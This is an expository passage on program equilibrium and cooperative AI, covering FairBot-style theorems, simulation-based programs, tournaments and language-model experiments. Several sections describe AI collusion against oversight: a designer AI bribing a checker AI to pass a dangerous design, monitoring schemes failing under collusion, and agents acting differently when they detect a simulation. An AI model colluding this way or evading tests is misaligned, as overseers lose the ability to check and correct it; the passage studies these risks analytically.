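Four texts did much to define the new field. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2020, set out a research agenda on preventing disastrous conflict between powerful AI systems. That December, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), by eight researchers from DeepMind and Oxford, set out a research program under the name Cooperative AI. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) proposed a game-theoretic agenda, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, surveyed the dangers.

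All four cite the theorems on cooperation between programs, but for different purposes.

| Text | Work cited | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clifton | LaVictoire and colleagues' 2014 paper on Löb's theorem; Critch's bounded theorem | Examples of game theory between agents that can read each other's code |
| Dafoe and colleagues | Barasz and colleagues; Critch's bounded theorem | Examples of cooperation that requires unusually deep mutual understanding |
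| Conitzer and Oesterheld | Barasz and colleagues; Critch's bounded theorem | A remedy for the fragility of programs that cooperate only with exact copies |
| Hammond and colleagues | Barasz and colleagues; the 2022 paper on DUPOC and CUPOD | Possible ways for AI agents to establish trust |

The citations are brief, and none explains how the proofs work or mentions Löb's theorem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* covers the theorems and Tennenholtz's work together in half a sentence, and it doesn't discuss logical counterfactuals or acausal trade. Its authors thanked Critch for comments and mentioned his agenda with Krueger in a footnote. But they dated their first draft to August 2019, before that agenda appeared, so the agenda probably didn't prompt the project.

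Clifton took up more of MIRI's questions than the others did, and his agenda also covers functional decision theory, logical induction and trade between agents that never meet. The most artificial assumption in the theorems about programs that read each other's code is that access to the code is perfectly reliable. Clifton made this a research problem by asking what happens when access is incomplete. Suppose two robots play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can check that the program's output controls the other's finger. He suggested looking at cryptographic methods for proving facts about physical objects, and at arms control. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, for example, countries let each other fly over their territory to observe military activity.

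Conitzer and Oesterheld used an example of two charitable funds run by AI to explain why exact copies are too strict a requirement. Each fund has $10,000 left to give away and values work on climate change at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar and cleaning the other town's streets at nothing.

- If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000 units.
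- If both give to climate work, each gets 40,000.
- If only one gives to climate work, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both funds publish their code, each could make its gift depend on the other's. But each AI may contain code specific to its own fund's causes, so a program that looks for an identical opponent would never find one. Programs that look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate avoid this problem.

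Conitzer and Oesterheld also cited Demski and Garrabrant on a limitation that these theorems share with Tennenholtz's. A program equilibrium describes rational designers choosing programs, but leaves open how an agent in such a game should reason or learn. MIRI's research on decision theory had mostly been about that question, but the new field started with few usable answers to it. Conitzer and Oesterheld noted that an AI may well face a near-copy of itself, because software, unlike people, is routinely copied. Yet they found that philosophers' work on decision theory gives little guidance on building a learning system that would cooperate with its near-copy.

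Hammond and colleagues list the 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues among studies of evidential decision theory and of cooperation with similar opponents. This placement is odd because the paper's main advance was cooperation between programs written quite differently. The citation may therefore not be evidence that the paper influenced their work.

In other cases, the ideas are similar but no link is documented. Dafoe and colleagues wrote that one player can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by committing to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates. This is close to FairBot's rule, but they drew on research about contracts, trade and war, and did not cite MIRI's work in that passage. Their version is also easier, because if only one player's choice is conditional, the other can see that it does better by cooperating. Löb's theorem becomes useful when each player's choice depends on the other's.

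Their real-world example, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, avoids the circularity in another way. American states that join promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise. Each state's action depends on how many have joined, which anyone can count, so no state has to predict what the others will do.

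The people overlap more than the citations suggest. Clifton helped organize the 2025 report, and Oesterheld was a major contributor. The advisers included Conitzer and Michael Dennis, one of Critch's coauthors on the DUPOC paper. Three people who co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* also took part. None of the report's 44 authors listed MIRI as an affiliation.

### The field's older roots

Most of cooperative AI comes from outside MIRI. Dafoe and colleagues traced the field mainly to research on multi-agent systems, which goes back to the 1970s. In 1997, the computer scientist Sarit Kraus argued for studying agents whose interests partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues said they were especially impressed by deep learning and by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. But they worried that these fields had concentrated on games like chess and Go, in which one side's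 gain is the other's loss. In their citation analysis, about 10–15% of machine learning papers' references to multi-agent research were to work on such games, compared with 2% for economics papers.

Clifton drew heavily on international relations. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states would ever fight, since a settlement could spare both sides the damage of war. His answers included the inability to make binding promises, private information about military strength, and prizes that can't be divided. Clifton used an example from Robert Powell to show that an indivisible prize need not lead to war. Suppose two countries each value a territory at 100, the first would win a war with probability 60%, and fighting would do each country damage worth 20. War is then worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. If they trust the same simulation of the war, they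 can award the territory by a lottery with the same odds, which is worth 60 to the first and 40 to the second.

The need for a separate field doesn't rest on MIRI's theorems either. Conitzer and Oesterheld used the Traveler's Dilemma, a standard puzzle from economics, to show that making each AI nearly perfect may not be enough. Two AIs jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower level. Each AI's payoff is that level plus a small bonus, which is 4 points for the AI that picked lower, or 2 points each if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9, but an AI that picks 6 against 7 gets 10. Picking one level below the other AI is better at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to pick 0 and get 2. They then provide the worst possible service, even though both care almost entirely about quality.

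MIRI's contribution to cooperative AI is fairly small and specific. It is mainly the proof that differently written programs can cooperate without being exploitable, and work on how an agent should reason about copies and predictors of itself. Some later work builds directly on this, including Oesterheld's simulation-based program, which is named after FairBot.

Cooperative AI also changed the purpose of the work. MIRI's 2014 agenda was about how to make an AI do what its makers intend. Dafoe and colleagues called this a "vertical" problem, between a person and a machine, and largely left it to others. They took the agents' goals as given and asked how several people or organizations, each perhaps represented by an AI, could do better together. On that view, one dominant AI is just one possible outcome. Clifton thought this outcome looked better at first sight for avoiding conflict, because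 a dominant actor has nobody left to fight, but he doubted that the full analysis would be so simple.

### Would several superintelligences act as one?

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about what the same ability to read code would mean for humanity. He imagined a world with humans and twenty superintelligences that have different goals, and he expected the superintelligences to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. People can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they couldn't take part in an arrangement that depends on such reasoning.

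Yudkowsky applied this to plans for having one AI check another's work. Suppose one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants staples, while the AI checking its designs secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. A smart enough checker could verify the commitment and approve the design. They could do this without exchanging a message that people could intercept. He concluded that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent.

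If he is right, MIRI's research on games between agents supports its old premise. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows many agents with different goals, so twenty AIs that reliably acted together could form one. The argument also affects Yudkowsky's 2008 fallback of making most AIs friendly. That plan could still work if most of them really were friendly, but people could no longer count on rivalry between unfriendly AIs to protect them.

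The theorems support parts of this argument. They show that two agents with opposed interests can cooperate in a single encounter, with no court to enforce the bargain. PrudentBot shows why people might be left out, since it defects against opponents that would cooperate no matter what it did. If people couldn't make their own actions depend on what the AIs do, or had nothing the AIs wanted, the AIs would have no selfish reason to include them.

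But being able to predict each other doesn't make agents cooperate, as the defecting agents with reflective oracles show. FairBots cooperate because someone programmed them to. Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence would rewrite itself to gain the benefits of cooperation, and Soares and Fallenstein found that even a causal decision theorist would do so if it expected others to copy it later. This is a plausible argument about what capable agents would choose to become, but the cooperation theorems don't establish it.

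The AIs would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. Yudkowsky's designer offers half the universe, but the checker might hold out for 60%. With twenty AIs, some could form a coalition against the rest. In the example of three pirates dividing gold, reading each other's programs doesn't stop such alliances from shifting. A group that keeps splitting and bargaining isn't much like a single agent, but people could fare just as badly in a war between superintelligences as under a single one.

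The claim that people couldn't participate is the least certain. FairBot only has to find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, which doesn't require understanding the opponent. Finding such a proof may take great intelligence, but checking it is mechanical, as with the Lean proofs that AI agents wrote for Duclaux and colleagues. In principle, a superintelligence could hand over its code with a proof that it will keep an agreement, and people could check the proof with a simple program they trust.

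Two obstacles remain. Someone would have to define mathematically what keeping the agreement means in the physical world, and people would have to know that the AI is running the code it has shown them. The second is Clifton's problem of the robot and the button. Superintelligences would also face both obstacles, though they might be much better at overcoming them.

Today's AI systems are also very different from the programs in the theorems. They are large neural networks, and nobody knows how to prove much about what such a network will do in an open-ended situation. Yudkowsky's argument allows for agents that have only probabilistic beliefs about each other's code. This fits neural networks better, but the theorems about proofs don't cover it, and it more closely resembles acausal trade, where each side has to estimate how the other decides.

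### Collusion as a problem of design

Researchers in cooperative AI generally treat mutual transparency as something people can choose to build, limit or forbid. This fits the theorems well in one respect, because the players in a program game are the designers, though it fits current technology less well. Hammond and colleagues wrote that agents able to read each other's code could in theory trust each other more, but that the idea had yet to find practical applications.

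The theorems also don't show whether cooperation is good for anyone else, because the Prisoner's Dilemma counts only the two players' payoffs. If the players are companies and "cooperate" means keeping prices high, the proof that two FairBots cooperate also proves that they will overcharge their customers. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2020, listing collusion and the exclusion of outsiders among the dangers of their field. They added that an agent good at understanding others and making credible promises is also likely to be good at making threats.

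Even so, they hypothesized that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate would usually do more good than harm. They argued that cooperation benefits those who take part, while improvements in coercion partly cancel out when everyone makes them. They also pointed to history, in which larger cooperating groups seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones. Yudkowsky's scenario could come true without refuting the hypothesis, because only his twenty superintelligences gain the new ability, so the improvement isn't widely shared.

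By 2025 collusion had become central to the field's account of risk. Hammond and colleagues made it one of their three main kinds of failure, along with conflict and miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together. They warned that many promising safety methods rely on AIs not cooperating, for instance when one AI monitors another or looks for flaws in its answers. Their warning resembles Yudkowsky's objection to such schemes, but it doesn't assume superintelligence or the ability to prove things about code. The concern has also reached the formal work on program games, where Duclaux and colleagues put "collusion" in the title of their 2026 paper.

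AIs may not need to read each other's code to collude. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations that began using pricing algorithms in 2017. Where two stations competed, the algorithms raised margins by 28%, apparently because they had learned that undercutting each other was unprofitable. The algorithms had only market data, such as past prices and information about competitors. AIs trained similarly might behave alike, as in the copy dilemma. That would be welcome if two copies of a model represented different people in a negotiation, but dangerous if one copy were supposed to report the other's misconduct. A developer who trained a model to cooperate with its copies would somehow have to teach it to distinguish these cases.

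Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on nanotechnology and AI, argued in 2022 that designers should be able to prevent collusion fairly easily by giving AIs different goals and training data and by restricting what they can tell each other. The theorems partly support this, since a FairBot that can't see its opponent's code can't prove anything about it. But Yudkowsky's designer and checker have different goals and exchange no secret messages, so those two precautions wouldn't stop them from colluding if each could predict the other well enough. Hammond and colleagues reported in 2025 that very few researchers had tested how well such safety schemes withstand collusion.

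## Simulation and language models in place of proofs

Useful proofs about large neural networks are mostly out of reach, but anyone who has a copy of one can run it. This makes simulation attractive as a replacement for proof, if it can avoid the endless regress that Howard noticed in programs that run each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to avoid it. His program, εGroundedFairBot, does one of two things:

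- With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent.
- Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against εGroundedFairBot and copies the resulting action.

### How mutual simulation ends

When two copies meet, each simulated copy cooperates outright with probability ε, which ends the chain of simulations. The chain has 1/ε levels on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 20 levels, and only about 0.6% of chains are longer than 100. The copy at the bottom cooperates and each copy above it does the same as the one below, so the two copies always cooperate, however long the chain is.

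Oesterheld compared the program to Tit for Tat in a repeated game. The bottom of the chain corresponds to the first round, in which Tit for Tat cooperates. Each level above it corresponds to a later round, in which Tit for Tat copies the opponent's last move. He also showed how to use this correspondence to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single round.

Whether two copies form a program equilibrium depends on ε. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. Then εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, a player's average payoff is 1, plus twice the probability that the other player cooperates, minus the probability that the player itself cooperates. The opponent therefore gets

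1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below ½, this rises with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. Always defecting earns 1 + 2ε, or 1.1 at ε = 0.05. At ε = ½ the two are equally good, and above that defecting is better. So two copies are in equilibrium as long as ε is greater than 0 and at most ½. (Oesterheld's payoffs were 3, 1, 4 and 0, for which the limit is ⅔.)

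The price of this method is that εGroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot:

| ε | Average length of a chain between two copies | εGroundedFairBot gets against DefectBot | DefectBot gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

εGroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so on average it gets less than the 1 that FairBot always gets, and it is not strictly unexploitable. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the simulations longer. Like FairBot, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have had 3 by defecting.

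MIRI's researchers had come close to the same idea when they moved from proofs to probabilities. Jessica Taylor described a program called NicerBot, which uses a reflective oracle to find the probability that its opponent cooperates. The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes a version that cooperates with a probability ε higher than its opponent's, and notes that this version is not a best response to itself, because an opponent that defects with probability ε still gets full cooperation and a payoff of 2 + ε instead of 2. Oesterheld's program removes this incentive because it is certain to cooperate only if its opponent is certain to cooperate.

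### Cooperation between provers and simulators

Programs that use different methods could easily have failed to cooperate with each other, as differently worded CliqueBots do. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proved that εGroundedFairBot and FairBot do cooperate:

1. If PA proves that εGroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates. This is FairBot's rule.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does εGroundedFairBot, whether it cooperates outright or copies what it sees in the simulation.
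3. PA can verify both steps. It therefore proves that if there is a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so both cooperate.

For FairBot, playing against εGroundedFairBot is much like playing against a copy of itself. CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because step 2 gives that implication directly.

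PrudentBot is harder to satisfy, because it requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, which εGroundedFairBot doesn't always do. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the requirement to defecting against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 when ε is 0.05. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and εGroundedFairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

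With suitable ε and θ, any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. This is good evidence that the four programs are robust in the way their designers wanted. Mixed pairs still take a lot of computation, because εGroundedFairBot has to carry out the whole proof search when it simulates a program that searches for proofs.

### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

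Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers games with any number of players, but εGroundedFairBot works only with two. With three players, each program that doesn't act outright must simulate both of the others. At ε = 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process has about a 5% chance of ever ending.

A program could simulate just one of the other players, chosen at random, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, constructed a game in which this fails. Players 2 and 3 can each either give all three players 3 points or take 8 points for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing, or move 3 points from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6. If player 2 takes the 8 points while player 3 gives, player 2 gets 11. To make this unprofitable, player 3 has to take the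 8 points too and player 1 has to move 3 points away from player 2, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 3 and finds that it takes the 8 points, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 is defecting or punishing player 2, and so can't tell which of them to penalize.

Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts as if in the first round of a repeated game. Otherwise it simulates all the players, including itself, in every earlier round. It passes them the sequence with some numbers removed from the start, which lowers their counts, so the process ends however many players there are. Each program also has access to the whole history, including who defected first. A simulated program cannot determine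 that it is in a simulation, just as a player in a repeated game may not know which round is the last.

With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than their threat point. This recovers almost all of Tennenholtz's theorem. But the computation can be enormous, because every simulation repeats all the earlier rounds. For two players and a count of 20, one program's decision takes 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) program runs, unless the computer stores and reuses results.

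Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based programs can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. Exactly which outcomes they can reach is still unknown. But Cooper and colleagues' programs still reach all payoffs above the threat points in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the three-player game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0.

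### A tournament between strangers

In an equilibrium, each program is a best response to the others, but programmers who have never met may submit quite different programs. In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong in which each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to answer. Anyone could enter, and the program with the highest total score won. There were 21 entries, some fairly intricate.

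According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the opponent's code and acted at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting.

These results don't justify concluding that reading code is useless. With so few entries and such close scores, another run of the same random programs might have produced a different winner. But a random program is also hard for an opponent to predict from a single simulation, since the real game may turn out differently. And conditional cooperation raises a program's score only if enough of the other programs respond to it, which these entrants had no way to arrange beforehand.

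### Eight programs and 21 equilibria

Whether conditional cooperators can establish themselves in a mixed population is easier to study when every outcome is known. Duclaux and colleagues used their Lean proofs for this purpose. They took eight programs, some of them from the 2013 tournament, and treated the choice among them as an ordinary game. Four of the eight were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four test their opponents by simulation:

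- TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's action.
- DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent.

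In this experiment, players got 2 each if both cooperated and 0 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1. Players could choose a program at random. The game has infinitely many equilibria, but all are blends of 21 "extreme" ones, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Extreme equilibria | Probability that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
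| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18, or about 0.61 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

DUPOC is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. It keeps exploiters out by defecting against both DefectBot and OBot. If a player chose CooperateBot more than two thirds of the time, for example, DefectBot would earn more than 3 × ⅔ = 2 against that player, so cooperating would no longer be the best reply. TitForTatBot also defects against DefectBot, so it can make up part of the remaining probability, but OBot exploits TitForTatBot.

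Duclaux and colleagues simulated evolution from 1,000 random starting mixtures of programs to see which equilibrium a population would reach. A program's share grew whenever it scored above the average. All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and in 955 CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot survived together. These three score equally well among themselves, so nothing removes the CooperateBots once the exploiters are gone.

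The result is fairly robust within this small simulation. When the researchers added one program that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC and another that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation. Two of the matches among the original eight programs depend on how long a proof that a search fails has to be, which is an unsolved question. The main results assume that those proofs don't fit within the budget. If they do, the figure is 95.9%. But the researchers chose which programs to include, and adding another could break the equilibrium.

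### When programs know less about each other

In the same study, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information each program gets about its opponent. Instead of the opponent's code, a program receives the probability that the opponent is each of the eight programs. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level of caution, such as 0.8.

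The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They blurred the information in two ways. One made a program most likely to be confused with programs that behave similarly, and the other with programs whose code looks similar.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With caution set to 0.8 and the blurring based on behavior, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was possible.

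| Caution | Confusion by behavior | Confusion by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below these thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges, where they cycled without settling and both sides cooperated about 20% of the time. The sharp thresholds depend on the assumption about failed proof searches. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also appear and disappear at lower levels of transparency.

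The exact numbers apply only to this list of programs. More generally, programs can cooperate without complete knowledge of the opponent if they don't require certainty. Dropping that requirement can make them exploitable, however. DUPOC is unexploitable when its opponent is known exactly, but a version that acts on probabilities can misclassify a defector as a cooperator.

### Language models that write the programs

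In all this work, people wrote the programs. Language models can now write them and read each other's. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well they do both.

The reading test used 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model was given a program's code and had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 87.6% of the programs. The researchers then replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so that a function name like "tit for tat" could not reveal the answer. o4-mini's accuracy fell only to 84.2%. Models were less accurate on programs that use random numbers.

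This is strong performance for models that are now well behind the best, but it is far from proof. A program that misjudges one opponent in eight could not be guaranteed to be unexploitable. The question was also easier than FairBot's, because an opponent that always cooperates doesn't read anyone's code.

In the writing test, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played ten rounds against each other. They did this ten times, and before each rewrite, each agent saw the other's previous program and the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each agent one of three instructions: maximize your payoff, maximize it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or use deception where it helps. They repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing.

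The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting colored coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points.

Agents of all three kinds generally scored highest against the cooperative ones. The cooperative agents were exploited but did not lose much. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In an evolutionary calculation based on the average scores, the plain payoff maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

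The programs read their opponents' code most in the first of the ten versions and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and turned into variants of Tit for Tat, which reacts to the opponent's moves and doesn't need its code. The agents still read each other's programs, but they did so between games, when they rewrote their own. Another language model, acting as judge, found that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

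So the experiment is weak evidence about program equilibrium in the strict sense. Over ten rounds, players can punish any defection before the last round without reading code. The theorems about FairBot concern a single-round game, which the study didn't include. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which agents trained by reinforcement learning did not settle on cooperation, even though they were transparent to each other.

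Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, approached the same idea from machine learning. They explained why one neural network can't simply take another's weights as input. A network may have billions of weights, and a second network big enough to process them would be even harder for the first to process. The weights are also a poor description of behavior, because rearranging a network's internal units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does.

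Their solution is to write each agent's strategy as ordinary code. A language model (again o4-mini) reads the opponent's code, writes a reply, and revises it using error messages and scores from trial games. Then the other side does the same. In three games in which both players always receive the same payoff, the agents found the best outcome at once or after a single revision. One of these games is easy for a careless learner to get wrong, because the choice that can earn each player 11 makes both lose 30 if the other player chooses wrongly. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, results varied widely and got worse towards the end. The method then returned the best pair of programs it had found.

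Neither player had a reason to exploit the other in any of these tasks. The method would probably fail in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because the language model reads the opponent's code only while writing its own program. The finished programs don't read each other, so each plays in a fixed way, and the best reply to any fixed way of playing is to defect.

### Agents whose weights nobody can read

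A deployed AI agent is a neural network with instructions, memory and tools, not a short Python program. Its developer usually keeps at least the weights secret. None of the experiments had agents read or simulate each other's networks.

Simulating an agent would not require understanding its weights, but the simulator would still have to run them and would need everything else that affects the agent's choice, such as what its owner has told it in private. The amount of computation may be acceptable, since a chain of 20 runs is not much for a decision that matters. A more serious problem is that the agent must behave in the simulation as it would in reality. In the theorems this holds because a program receives the same input both times. A real agent might notice small differences, cooperate when it seems to be in a simulation, and defect otherwise.

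Duclaux and colleagues considered players who can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently in the actual match. They proved that, if neither player chooses a program at random, reading programs adds nothing, and the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an agent on sample cases does not rule out such replacements if the agent can distinguish the samples from the real case. Showing an opponent more of an agent therefore helps only if it reveals what the agent will do in the actual match.

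The experiments with language models suggest a more practical arrangement, in which an agent with unreadable weights writes a short program and lets the program act for it. Opponents then only have to understand the program. Cooper and colleagues mention smart contracts, programs that make payments automatically on a public ledger, as one setting that program games could describe. An agent that has put its money into such a contract can't back out of the payment, whatever its weights would lead it to do. But the contract binds the agent only in the transactions that the contract controls.
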